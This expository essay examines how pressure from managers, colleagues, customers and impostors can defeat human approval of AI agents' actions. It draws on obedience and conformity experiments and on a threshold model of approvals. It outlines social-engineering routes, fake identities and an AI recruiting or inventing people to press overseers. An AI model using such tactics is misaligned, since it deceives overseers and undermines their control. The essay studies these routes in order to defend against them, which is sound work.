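# How social pressure from third parties can defeat human oversight of AI systems

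## Human oversight and the pressure other people put on it

Human oversight of an AI system means a person watches what the system does and can correct or stop it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as a deliberate activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and they judge it by how much it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. Laws such as the EU's AI Act require it for high-risk systems. One common form is approval, in which the system proposes an action and waits until a person says yes or no. Software developers get such requests daily when they work with coding agents, which are language-model programs that edit files and run commands by themselves. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, cite an April 2026 survey in which 59% of developers reported using AI agents, up from 31%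 in a larger 2025 survey.

Much of the research on approval concerns only the person and the machine, but at work other people are usually involved. Suppose an AI agent maintains an online retailer's payment system and asks an engineer to approve a change, so that payments to newly added bank accounts no longer wait a day for a manual check. There is little evidence that this is safe. The automated tests pass, but none of them covers fraud, and the engineer cannot find out who first wanted the change. While she is reading, four messages arrive. Her manager writes that the director expects the change to be live tonight. A teammate writes that everyone else is happy with it and she is holding things up. A customer waiting for a refund writes for the third time, in capitals, and copies in a journalist. A man who signs as head of finance at a supplier writes that deliveries will stop tomorrow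 unless the retailer pays into the supplier's new account today.

None of the four has told her whether the change is safe.

The engineer is the *overseer*, a person with the authority to approve, refuse or stop an AI system's action. The other four are *third parties*, a term that covers anyone the overseer deals with except the AI system under review. It includes the supplier's head of finance even if he doesn't exist. *Social pressure* is influence that comes from who is asking, how many are asking or how insistently they ask, rather than from evidence about the action.

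### Pressure or evidence?

To separate the two, the engineer can rewrite each message as an unsigned note in a neutral tone, leaving out the sender's rank and the number of senders. She can then see what is left that bears on her decision.

The manager's message becomes "the change should go live tonight", which is a wish about timing. The teammate's becomes "people like this change". If the teammate had written "I ran last month's fraud cases through the new path and it stopped all of them", the note would have kept its force, even coming from an intern. Without the capitals and the journalist, the customer's three emails leave only the fact that a refund is late. Refusing therefore does real harm, but only a little, since someone can send the refund by hand. The supplier's message leaves a checkable claim that the bank details have changed and money is due. The engineer should give that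 claim no weight until a colleague has phoned the supplier on a number the retailer already had. This is *independent confirmation*, checking a request through a channel the requester did not supply. Until then, the message is, if anything, a reason not to approve the change, because the manual check exists to catch requests that combine a new account with a one-day deadline.

Pressure from a senior person is harder to judge because senior people often do know more. The manager may have read a fraud analysis that the engineer hasn't, but then the analysis is the evidence, and she can ask to see it. If he can't share it, she can give some weight to his record on similar questions, but not to his rank alone. He may also have the authority to accept a known risk on the company's behalf. In that case he is making the decision and the approval should carry his name, but his authority doesn't make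 the change any safer.

An overseer should take similar care when counting the people who vouch for a change. Five colleagues' assurances are better evidence than one's if each colleague checked the change separately, but if all five only read the same reassuring message in the team chat, their assurances are about as strong as the message author's alone.

### Other ways an approval goes wrong

*Automation bias* is the habit of trusting a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly regardless of their experience, even though nobody had pressured them to accept the suggestions.

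Routine can weaken oversight as much as social pressure can. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, even though the experiment involved no manager or customer. They blocked about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic was making the case for a product that replaces these prompts. The testers were also not guarding their own code, so people at their real jobs may do better.

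That result limits what social pressure can explain. If overseers approve requests without reading them, nobody needs to pressure them into approving. Pressure matters when people do review requests, and they review some more carefully than others. Anthropic also reports that users of its coding agent reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans it proposes. A change to a payment system is closer to a plan than to an individual permission request.

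Direct persuasion by the AI is a separate problem from third-party pressure, because the arguments come from the system under review. One can limit what the system is allowed to say or have someone else assess the action. But if the system recruits a person to speak for it, or invents one, the overseer sees a third party making the request, and the same problems arise as with any other third-party pressure.

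Bribery and threats work by changing what the overseer personally stands to gain or lose. "Approve this or look for another job" is a threat, but a manager's week of silence after a refusal is harder to classify. The EDPS observes that operators may leave a system's output alone because they fear the consequences of overriding it, particularly if the system later proves right. They can have this fear even if nobody has threatened them. The most workable way to distinguish bribery and threats from social pressure is by whether there is an explicit offer or penalty. Unspoken disapproval, and the fear of it, count as social pressure.

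### What an effective overseer needs

The most useful account of what pressure might damage comes from Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They hold that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions are met:

- *Causal power*: the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- *Epistemic access*: the overseer knows enough about the situation, including the risk and what would reduce it.
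- *Self-control*: the overseer can decide for any of the available courses of action and follow through.
- *Fitting intentions*: the overseer wants to reduce the risk, while giving suitable weight to other interests.

On their account, the first three together make a person morally responsible, so effectiveness amounts to moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. All of these are matters of degree.

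Sterz and colleagues then list sixteen factors that help or hinder an overseer, from stop buttons to exhaustion. They do not present the list as complete, and it does not include pressure from other people. The nearest entries are role conflicts, accountability and time pressure, so working out which conditions social pressure damages takes some inference.

Fitting intentions look the most vulnerable to this pressure. The engineer can still refuse, and she knows that the evidence is thin, but the messages may change her aim from keeping the payment system safe to making the messages stop. Some evidence from inside organisations supports this. The EDPS cites experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, in which employees tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, whether or not the company had spelled those interests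 out. However, fitting intentions include a proper regard for users, so an engineer who takes the late refund into account is doing her job. If the third email moves her more than the first did, something other than that regard is influencing her.

The overseer has less epistemic access when she mistakes the teammate's confidence for knowledge, or when the deadline leaves her no time to check. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about permission requests from AI agents. They found that practitioners' scrutiny of these requests varied with time pressure, as well as with trust, the importance of the task and the consequences of the action.

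Social pressure probably leaves an overseer's self-control intact most of the time. Sterz and colleagues give severe examples of losing it, namely sleep deprivation, intoxication, a seizure, and work so dull that no normal person could attend to it. An angry email is not that severe. But an overseer might have lost self-control if she has decided to refuse and then cannot bring herself to send the refusal to a man who is standing at her desk and shouting.

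Overseers under social pressure normally keep their causal power too, because the refuse button still works. They lose it when their organisation forbids or ignores refusals. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, and advisers had the authority to override it. The EDPS recounts that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Sterz and colleagues call such an option a pseudo-option.

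Pseudo-options may also make overseers feel less responsible. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. An AI aid left each participant with six, four, two or only one of six possible actions. Those with a single action felt less morally responsible when the drone crashed, while the other three groups did not differ from one another. It is a reasonable guess that a manager who will accept only one answer has the same effect, but in this study the restriction came from software.

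### Informational and normative influence

Social psychologists distinguish two ways that other people influence a judgement, in a line of research best known for Solomon Asch's conformity experiments. In *informational influence*, a person yields because they think the others know better, as the engineer would if she approved thinking "he must have seen the fraud figures". In *normative influence*, a person yields to avoid disapproval or conflict while privately disagreeing, as she would if she approved thinking "this is a mistake, but I can't face another week of it".

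A person under informational influence would give the same answer in a secret ballot, because her belief has changed, while a person under normative influence would go back to refusing. The two therefore need different remedies. Asking the manager what he actually knows can correct a mistaken belief about his knowledge, but it does not help someone who already thinks he is wrong and needs an easier way to refuse.

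Informational influence is often reasonable, and workplaces depend on it, but it goes wrong when the others know no more than the overseer does. Normative influence carries no information about the action. A single message can exert both, and people are not always good judges of which one moved them, since it is more comfortable to remember trusting a manager than fearing him.

A person under pressure may respond with obedience or conformity. *Obedience* is doing what someone with recognised authority asks, as when the engineer approves because her manager told her to. *Conformity* is moving one's answer toward a group's without being told to, and the teammate's message encourages this.

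### The approval threshold

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which overseers collect cues until the evidence warrants stepping in. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, use the same theory to separate two things that can go wrong, sensitivity (how well a person can tell errors from sound outputs) and response bias (how readily the person reports an error given the evidence they perceive). For approvals, response bias is set by the *approval threshold*, which is how strong the signs of harm must be before the overseer refuses.

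To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose the overseer scores each request by how much evidence of harm it shows. Scores for harmless requests follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores for harmful requests follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. The curves overlap, so no threshold separates harmful from harmless requests perfectly.

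An overseer who refuses everything above 1 catches 84% of harmful requests, because her threshold is one standard deviation below the harmful mean. She also wrongly refuses 16% of harmless requests, because the threshold is one standard deviation above the harmless mean. If pressure pushes the threshold up to 2, the harmful mean, she catches only half of the harmful requests and wrongly refuses about 2% of the harmless ones. The last two rows of the table apply these rates to 1,000 requests, of which 50 are harmful.

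| | Refuses above 1 | Refuses above 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful requests refused | 84% | 50% |
| Share of harmless requests refused | 16% | 2% |
| Harmful requests approved, out of 50 | 8 | 25 |
| Harmless requests refused, out of 950 | 151 | 22 |

Harmful approvals have tripled, but total mistakes have dropped from 159 to 47, so an organisation that looks only at total mistakes would conclude that its overseer had improved.

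Whether she has depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. On these curves, a reading of *x* is exp(2*x* − 2) times as likely to come from a given harmful request as from a given harmless one. At a reading of 1 that ratio is 1, and at 2 it is about 7.4. There are 19 harmless requests for every harmful one, so a threshold of 1 is right if approving a harmful request is 19 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. A threshold of 2 is right if it is about 2.6 times as bad (19 divided by 7.4). That figure may be too high for a correction to a help page, but it looks far too low for a payment system that can send money it will never get back. So pressure does not always make decisions worse, since an overcautious overseer may need a push. But the push comes from how loudly people ask, which has no fixed relation to how bad a mistake would be.

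The table also applies the shifted threshold to every request. Someone who wants one particular harmful request approved needs to shift the threshold only once. That raises the request's chance of approval from 16% to 50% and hardly changes the overseer's yearly figures.

Informational influence can be modeled the same way. If the engineer subtracts 1 from every reading because her manager seems so sure, her decisions are the same as if she had raised her threshold from 1 to 2, so no one can tell from approval records alone which happened. If the manager were actually more confident about harmless requests than harmful ones, that confidence would be evidence, and using it would help her tell the two kinds of request apart.

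Haste can also lower sensitivity. If a rushed reading leaves the two means 1 apart instead of 2, a threshold midway between them catches 69% of harmful requests and wrongly refuses 31% of harmless ones, both worse than before. Telling a rushed overseer to be stricter would catch more harmful requests but also refuse more harmless ones, so she needs the lost reading time restored.

### The argument in four premises

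The case that social pressure can defeat human oversight rests on four premises.

1. Overseers sometimes approve under pressure what they would refuse on the evidence.
2. People who approve AI actions are exposed to such pressure.
3. Someone who wants an approval can create the pressure on purpose.
4. Existing safeguards leave much of it in place.

If all four hold, people can use pressure to get past an overseer. This may not be the most common way, since Anthropic's experiment suggests that inattentive overseers let a great deal through even when no one pressures them.

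The first premise is about cause, so a record of bad approvals cannot establish it. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers and found that, among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Pressure could explain this, but so could habit, fatigue or a fair judgement that most commands are harmless. To test the premise, researchers would need to put the same request to comparable people with and without the pressure. Ideally, the participants would do such work for a living, since a volunteer in a laboratory has less to lose by giving way.

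There is already decent evidence from workplaces for the second. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 24 developers at a large multinational software company and a survey of 2,590. Developers there named productivity pressures among the things that make AI-assisted code more burdensome to review, and that burden can lead to shallow or skipped reviews. The Polish managers who forbade overrides are another example, although their advisers were supervising a simple profiling tool, not an agent. This evidence doesn't establish how often the pressure is strong enough to change a decision.

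The third premise turns a management problem into a security problem. Accidental pressure falls on harmless and harmful requests alike, but a person who creates pressure deliberately will aim it at the request that would otherwise fail. *Social engineering* means deceiving or pressuring someone into granting access or approval that the rules would deny. The supplier's head of finance may be an example. If the angry customer's emails came from an invented account, that account would be a *sock puppet*, a false online identity run by someone who pretends to be an independent person. The customer could also be real and sincere, and angry because somebody has told her that the engineer is holding back her refund. She would then be a *deceived bystander*, a real person who passes on pressure because others have misled her. She would be harder to deal with than a sock puppet, because a check would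 confirm that she exists.

The fourth point is the easiest to overstate, because guidance on oversight does mention organisations. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that appear to preserve control but weaken it in practice, and recommends checking whether reviewers have the time, authority and organisational protection to judge independently. The EDPS suggests having a second person review critical decisions. Such measures might stop a lot of pressure from inside the organisation. But a second reviewer who answers to the same manager and has read the same email from the supplier may add very little.

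## Obedience to superiors

The engineer's manager wrote that the director expects the payment change to be live tonight, but he did not order her to approve it. If she approves it because he wants her to, she is still obeying him, because obedience includes acting on hints as well as commands.

Psychologists often use a narrower definition. *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* (2023) defines obedience as complying with a legitimate authority's demand after feeling conflict over it, because the person sees the demand as immoral. That fits an engineer who is sure the change will let fraud through. Most overseers are less sure, and an order can settle the matter before they feel any conflict. Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, borrows the organisation theorist Herbert Simon's idea of a *zone of acceptance*, within which a subordinate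 follows a superior's instructions without weighing their merits. Outside it, she treats them as proposals to judge. An approval step is only worth having if the actions under review fall outside the overseer's zone.

People who obeyed an order tend to say afterwards that they had no choice, while people who conformed to a group tend to insist that they made up their own minds. So an organisation that interviews its overseers after a bad approval will probably hear more about orders than about pressure from colleagues, regardless of how much each influenced the decision.

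Obedience also differs from reasonable deference to a superior's knowledge. But superiors usually have knowledge as well as rank, and the best-known experiments on obedience didn't fully separate the effects of the two.

### The shock experiments at Yale

For *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, Milgram (1963) recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50 for what they believed was a study of memory at Yale University. The men included postal clerks, salesmen, engineers and labourers. Each received $4.50, which he could keep whatever happened after he arrived.

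1. The participant met a second man, who was secretly working for the experimenter, and the two drew slips of paper to decide who would be "teacher" and who "learner". Both slips had "Teacher" on them, so the participant always got that role.
2. The experimenter, in a grey technician's coat, strapped the learner into a chair in the next room and attached an electrode to his wrist. He said that the shocks could be extremely painful but would cause no permanent tissue damage.
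3. The participant sat down at a generator with 30 switches, running from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. The labels began at "Slight Shock" and reached "Danger: Severe Shock" two switches before the end. He received a real 45-volt shock as a sample.
4. He tested the learner's memory for pairs of words. After each wrong answer he had to announce the voltage, press the switch and move up one level for the next mistake. The learner, who received no shocks, gave about three wrong answers for every right one.
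5. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts and then went silent. The experimenter told the participant to treat silence as a wrong answer.
6. When the participant balked, the experimenter used up to four prods in a fixed order. They began with "Please continue", went on to "The experiment requires that you continue" and "It is absolutely essential that you continue", and ended with "You have no other choice, you must go on". If the participant still refused, the session was over.

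None of the 40 men stopped before 300 volts. Five refused to go past it, nine more stopped after giving shocks of 315 to 375 volts, and 26 went all the way to 450. Many of them sweated, trembled and stuttered. Fourteen Yale psychology students who had read a detailed description of the experiment had predicted, on average, that 1.2% of people would reach 450 volts. A company may have no better grounds than those students had for expecting its own reviewers to stand up to a director.

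The result alone does not establish that the orders caused the shocks, since the men might have been willing to give strong shocks anyway. To check this, Milgram let 40 other participants choose the level of every shock, as he describes in *The Perils of Obedience*. They chose less than 60 volts on average, and 38 of them never went beyond 150 volts, the level at which the learner first protested loudly.

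### What raised and lowered obedience

Milgram ran more than twenty versions of the experiment. In *Meta-Milgram*, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) checked the counts for each version against Milgram's handwritten data sheets. The table lists the versions most relevant to an overseer. The learner only pounded on the wall in the first version listed, but cried out in pain in the others.

| Version | Went to 450 volts |
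|---|---|
| Learner only pounds on the wall | 26 of 40 |
| Learner cries out from the next room | 25 of 40 |
| Participant chooses the shock level | 1 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves and gives orders by telephone | 9 of 40 |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Two fellow teachers urge the participant on | 29 of 40 |
| Two experimenters give opposite orders | 0 or 4 of 20 |
| Participant reads the questions, someone else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 |
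| A fellow participant suggests raising the shocks | 4 of 20 |
| A fellow participant is put in charge of the shocks | 11 of 20 |

When the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, about a third as many people obeyed to the end as when he was in the room. He knew just as much about electric shocks in both cases, so a loss of expertise can't explain the drop. Participants seem to have found it easier to refuse a man they didn't have to face, which points to normative influence. The experimenter could often get a disobedient participant to resume by walking back into the laboratory. Some participants avoided refusing by giving weaker shocks than he had ordered while assuring him over the telephone that they were following the schedule. An overseer can similarly avoid refusing a request by leaving it unanswered until it expires.

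Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, cite a comparison across all the versions that supports this reading. An average of 11% of participants went to the end in versions where they could stop without directly clashing with the experimenter, compared with 55% in versions where stopping required a clash. The two groups of versions also differed in other ways, so the whole gap can't be attributed to fear of confrontation.

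In the version with two fellow teachers, both worked for the experimenter. One walked away from the generator after 150 volts and the other after 210, and the experimenter then ordered the participant to carry on alone. Thirty-six of the 40 participants refused at some point. Most of them denied that the other two had made the difference, which is hard to reconcile with the 25 of 40 who obeyed without fellow teachers. Fellow teachers who urged the participant to continue had much less effect, raising the number who obeyed from 25 to 29. Perhaps the experimenter had already persuaded nearly everyone who could be persuaded.

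Disagreement between superiors was about as effective as the refusals. Two experimenters of equal rank sat at the same desk, and at 150 volts one told the participant to stop while the other told him to continue. Eighteen of the 20 participants stopped at that point, one had stopped earlier, and one stopped a step later. Haslam and colleagues count four people who went to the maximum, because they use a later part of the same sessions, the first part having ended at 150 volts. On either count, most participants stopped despite the order to continue. Some tried to work out which experimenter was in charge, so a disagreement may protect an overseer only until she learns which superior ranks higher.

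The people who only assisted had the highest obedience rate in the table. They read out the questions while another person pressed the switches, and 37 of 40 stayed to the end. Milgram reports that they held whoever pressed the switch responsible. He thought this version was the closest to everyday life, where people often carry out only one step in a series of actions.

The last two rows of the table suggest that a person with no rank can pass on a superior's authority. When the experimenter left the room and a fellow participant proposed raising the shocks, four of 20 people obeyed him up to the highest level. Eleven of 20 did so when the experimenter had given the fellow participant authority to set the levels. The groups were small, but the difference is relevant to any message that claims to relay a director's wishes.

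Haslam and colleagues also pooled the versions, leaving out two in which going to 450 volts meant disobeying the experimenter. The remaining 21 versions had 740 participants, of whom 43.6% went to the end. They coded each version for 14 features and used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changed the odds of obedience with the others held fixed. Eight features mattered. People obeyed more when the experimenter told them explicitly to raise the shocks and when they had only an indirect part in giving them. They obeyed less when the experimenter was away, when two experimenters contradicted each other, when fellow teachers refused, and when the learner was physically close or was a friend or relative. Unexpectedly, they also obeyed more when an ordinary fellow participant took the experimenter's role, once the analysis allowed for the other features. Haslam and colleagues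 suspect that overlap between the features produced this last result.

Explicit direction had the largest effect, multiplying the odds of reaching 450 volts by about sixteen, going by the published coefficient. The prestige of the setting made no detectable difference, and 19 of 40 people reached 450 volts in a shabby Bridgeport office with no visible link to Yale. These estimates deserve some caution because several features varied in only one version of the experiment. For example, fellow teachers refused in only one version, which had 40 participants, so a regression cannot separate the effect of their refusal from that of anything else peculiar to those sessions.

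### Later replications

Ethics rules now prevent anyone from repeating Milgram's full procedure, so Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, stopped his 70 participants at 150 volts, after the learner's protest. In the original data, 79% of the people who continued past that point went on to the end, and Burger used this to estimate what his participants would have done. The share willing to continue was only slightly lower than in the 1960s. Some participants first watched another teacher refuse, and they obeyed as often as those who did not see a refusal. This is a reason not to rely too much on the Yale experiment with two defiant teachers, although Burger used only one.

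Doliński, Grzyb and colleagues tested 80 people in Poland using a shock generator with ten switches (*Would You Deliver an Electric Shock in 2015?*, 2017). Smith's *New Milgram replication in Poland finds 90 per cent of participants willing* (2017) reports that 90% pressed the tenth switch after hearing the learner scream. The researchers also wanted to compare male and female learners, but too few people refused for the comparison to mean much.

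Grzyb and Dolinski used ten switches again, with 40 people in each of two groups, and told everyone at least three times that they could leave and keep their money. In the group with the usual role, 90% went to the end. Participants in the other group first taught the learner the material, which was meant to make them feel more responsible for him, and 77.5% went to the end. The difference was not statistically significant, but the experimenter had to prod the second group more often.

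The replications show that most people will still take the early steps when a man in charge tells them to. The 90% figures are not evidence that people have become more obedient since Milgram's experiment, in which 26 of 40 continued to the end. They count people who reached the tenth switch, which stands for 150 volts, a third of the way up the original scale, and Grzyb and Dolinski had also removed the cry in which the learner demands to leave.

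### Objections to the shock experiments

Some participants did not believe the shocks were real. Milgram reported that nearly all participants believed they were, and that on average they rated the last shocks at 13.4 out of 14 for pain. But Perry and colleagues (2020) found in his records that people who believed in the shocks obeyed less than people who had doubts. The overall obedience rate therefore overstates how many people will knowingly hurt a stranger on request.

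It is hard to say how much participants' later accounts overstate their disbelief, since people who have done something shameful have a motive to remember doubting it. One woman who obeyed to the end shook with nerves throughout and begged the learner's forgiveness afterwards. Months later she wrote that her "mature and well-educated brain" had never believed he was getting shocks. Disbelief also can't explain why participants who were given orders went so much higher than those who chose their own shock levels, almost all of whom kept the voltage low. Both groups faced the same generator and heard the same cries.

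People asked to approve something are usually unsure whether it will cause harm. An engineer who thinks "surely somebody has tested this" is in much the same position as a participant in Milgram's experiments who thought Yale would never let him injure a man. An order is easier to obey when the person receiving it is unsure that anything bad will happen.

*Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026), a critique of how social psychologists present human nature, cites archival work suggesting that Milgram repeatedly adjusted his procedure until it produced high compliance. Haslam and colleagues add that, on the tapes, the experimenter often went well beyond the four scripted prods. The 65% obedience rate is therefore closer to what a persistent designer can achieve with ordinary people after some practice, and is not an estimate of how often people obey harmful orders in everyday life. It overstates the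 effect of a manager's passing remark, but it may not overstate the effect of pressure from someone who badly wants a particular approval, because that person can also adjust their approach.

The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher question whether this was obedience at all. They argue that participants continued out of *engaged followership*, meaning that they identified with the experimenter and believed in the scientific work he stood for. Participants' responses to the prods give this account some support. Polite requests usually got people to continue, but Grzyb and Dolinski note that participants always refused after the fourth prod, the only outright command. FORRT's *Obedience to Authority* summarises a similar finding by Burger, Girgis and Manning in 2011, that people complied less as the prods became more forceful.

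Grzyb and Dolinski doubt the followership account. They point out that a polite request from someone in charge can work as an order, and that "you have no other choice" contradicted the promise that participants could leave. They also cite an experiment in which people obeyed just as much when the study was described as commercial market research, a cause few would suffer for. The followership account also doesn't easily explain one of the versions that produced the most obedience, because social psychologists who rated that version thought participants would identify more with the learner than with the experimenter.

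The evidence does not settle whether people obey superiors because they dread a confrontation or because they believe in the goal, and each explanation could be true of different people. The answer affects which remedies would work. A way to refuse without a confrontation should help overseers who approve a launch out of dread, but it won't help much with those who believe in the launch, because they never wanted to refuse. A rule that forbids managers to order an approval would also have little effect on believers, since they may be persuaded by a remark that isn't an order, such as "the whole team is counting on this release".

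### Nurses and auditors

Unlike laboratory volunteers, who have no training in refusing, nurses are responsible for guarding against the misuse of medicines. In an experiment by Hofling and colleagues (1966), a man posing as a doctor they didn't know telephoned nurses and asked them to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten. He said he would sign for it later. The researchers had invented the drug and put a labelled bottle of it in the cabinet. The requested dose was an overdose, the drug was not on the hospital's approved list, and hospital rules forbade giving it on the basis of such a call. Twenty-one of the 22 nurses would have given it.

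Orders by telephone can work very well, even though they worked poorly at Yale. The most likely reason is that a telephone call from the experimenter was a strange way to run an experiment, while taking instructions from doctors was a large part of a nurse's day. In Simon's terms, the doctor's order fell within the nurses' zone of acceptance. The nurses also had no experience with the drug that might have led them to question the order.

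Rank and Jacobson (1977) changed some of those conditions. The nurses in their study were ordered to give an excessive dose of a drug they knew, and they could talk to other people before acting. Most of them refused, which rules out the view that professionals simply do what a doctor tells them. Consultation may have helped them refuse, since Milgram's own explanations for obedience included the lack of time to think and of any chance to discuss the situation with others. Their knowledge of the drug may also have helped, because a nurse who knows a drug can see for herself that the dose is wrong. The study changed both conditions at once, and it came eleven years after the earlier study, so we can't tell from it how much either contributed.

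Auditors are a closer match to the engineer, because their job is to refuse to sign when the figures are wrong. Lord and DeZoort (2001) studied auditors' willingness to sign off an account with a material misstatement, an error big enough to mislead people who rely on the accounts. According to Wang, whose own experiment puts AI agents in the auditor's place, auditors were more willing to sign when a superior had told them to than when they had received no such instruction, but pressure from peers made no significant difference. The evidence about the account was the same either way, so this is the kind of comparison that the first premise needs. Its weakness is that auditors who say in an experiment that they would sign don't risk their careers, as they might by signing a real account.

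The same two researchers got a similar result in an earlier experiment, in which auditors were more likely to break professional norms after a manager or partner gave them an improper instruction. Other work that Wang reviews suggests that auditors with little commitment to their profession are most at risk.

Newer experiments show that pressure can push auditors away from approval as well as towards it. Dong and colleagues varied which evidence a supervisor emphasised, and auditors rated the risk in an estimate higher or lower accordingly. Black and colleagues put review partners in a situation meant to increase pressure to conform, and the partners became more cautious. An overseer whose superiors are known to punish bad approvals may likewise refuse too often. In the payment example, the manager endangers the retailer by mentioning the director, but he could protect it just as much by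 writing "take until Thursday if you need it".

### Orders to approve an AI system's action

When ordered to, people do things that they would not otherwise do with the same information. The experiments found this in auditors as well as volunteers. None of the experiments involved an AI system, so it is unknown how large the effect is when the order concerns an AI system's action.

The shock experiments can be put on the same scale as the threshold example, in which pressure moved the overseer's threshold by one standard deviation and raised her approval of harmful requests from 16% to 50%. If going to 450 volts counts as approving a harmful request, the change from 1 in 40 participants without orders to 25 in 40 with them corresponds to a shift of about 2.3 standard deviations. Orders by telephone had less effect than orders given in person, but still correspond to a shift of about 1.2.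 These figures are rough because only one participant without orders went to 450 volts. If two more had done so, the shift of 2.3 would have been about 1.8.

Several features of approval work make the overseer's position worse than that of the participant at the shock generator. Her manager can affect her pay and her future, while the experimenter had no such power over participants. She also does not see the people who will lose money. At Yale, obedience fell from 25 of 40 participants to 16 when the learner sat in the same room, and to 12 when the participant had to hold the learner's hand to the shock plate. The AI system carries out the action, so she can feel that she has only assisted, like the people who read out the questions. Requests also tend to come in a series. One explanation for the original results is that each shock was only slightly stronger than the one before, which left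 no obvious place to stop. An engineer who has let an agent read the payment records, and then correct a few of them, may find it just as awkward to object when it asks to change the checks.

Other differences make it easier for her to refuse. Refusing is part of her job, whereas a participant who refused was spoiling someone else's experiment. She knows the system better than the participants knew the shock generator, and she can usually ask a colleague or wait until morning. The nurses in the 1977 study had similar advantages, and most of them refused.

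Distance from the manager probably won't protect the engineer much. Participants obeyed less in the telephone version of the experiment, but in many offices orders normally arrive by chat, and in that respect she is more like Hofling's nurses than the volunteers at Yale. The manager's wording deserves more attention. When nobody told participants to raise the voltage, 12% went to the end, compared with 49% when somebody did. A manager who wants the engineer's own judgement should ask what she thinks of the change before mentioning what the director expects.

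## Conformity with colleagues and majorities

The teammate who wrote that everyone else was happy with the payment change has no authority over the engineer, and neither do the five colleagues who gave it a thumbs-up. Nobody has told her to approve it, so refusing would not be disobedience. But suppose she meant to refuse, then saw the five thumbs-up and began to wonder what she had missed, or how she would look as the only person objecting. If she then approves the change, she has conformed, because she has moved her answer toward the group's.

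### Asch's line experiments

The best-known experiments on conformity used a task with an obvious right answer. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes how groups of seven to nine male college students took turns saying aloud which of three lines was the same length as a line on another card. The two wrong lines were off by between 0.75 and 1.75 inches. All but one of the students were working for Asch, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. The real participant answered after nearly all of them.

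People who do Asch's line-matching task alone make mistakes less than 1% of the time. The 123 participants who faced a unanimous group went along with its wrong answer 36.8% of the time. About a quarter of them never went along, while a few did nearly every time. The group put its case very mildly, because Asch had told its members to speak clearly and firmly but not to argue with the participant, look directly at him or act surprised at his answers (Asch, 1956, *Studies of Independence and Conformity*).

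Three opponents influenced participants about as much as a larger group did. Participants gave the wrong answer 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two, 31.8% against three, and between 31% and 37% against larger groups of up to 15. *Group Size and Conformity* (Bond, 2005) pooled 125 experiments of this kind and found that when people answered publicly, adding members to the majority made only a small difference. Larger groups had more influence when people sat in separate booths and answered privately, but only ten experiments covered that case. Three thumbs-up may therefore weigh on the engineer about as much as ten, so somebody who wanted to fake a majority might need only a few fake approvals.

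### One ally

Asch then gave some participants a partner who answered correctly, and their errors fell to a quarter of the earlier level. Participants liked the partner and said he gave them confidence, but denied that he was the reason they had resisted the majority.

A dissenting partner reduced participants' errors even when the partner was also wrong. In another version, one member of the group chose a line even further from the correct length than the majority's choice, and participants' errors dropped to 9%, about the same as with a truthful partner. When the dissenter's line was wrong but closer to the correct length than the majority's, the majority's effect fell by only about a third. So a colleague who objects to the payment change for a poor reason might still make it easier for the engineer to refuse for a good one.

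In one series, the partner answered correctly for six rounds and then joined the majority, and participants' errors rose to roughly the level of people who had never had a partner. Errors rose less when the partner left the room for an appointment with the dean that he had mentioned beforehand. If the one teammate who shared the engineer's doubts writes "actually, I'm fine with it now", the engineer may be as vulnerable to group pressure as if the teammate had never spoken up.

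### Private answers

Some of the participants who yielded had decided that they were wrong and the majority was right, which is informational influence. Others yielded for normative reasons, either because they did not want to spoil the experimenter's results or because they saw their disagreement as a personal defect that they had to hide. Interviews are a poor way to measure how much each kind of influence contributed, particularly since everyone who yielded underestimated how often they had done so.

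Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, tried to separate the two kinds of influence by making answers private. Their participants were 101 psychology students at New York University. In the face-to-face version, each participant answered aloud alongside three people working for the experimenters. In the anonymous version, four real participants sat behind partitions and answered by pressing buttons. Each believed the lights on his panel showed the other three people's answers, but an assistant controlled the lights. Participants had the same information as in the face-to-face version, but the partitions should have removed most of the fear of disapproval.

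Each participant judged 36 sets of lines, and the others gave wrong answers on 24 of them. The table shows the average number of times participants went along with those wrong answers.

| Situation | Errors out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Face to face | 7.1 |
| Anonymous | 5.9 |
| Anonymous, with a prize for the most accurate groups | 12.5 |
| Anonymous, after writing their own answer on a pad and before erasing it | 3.9 |
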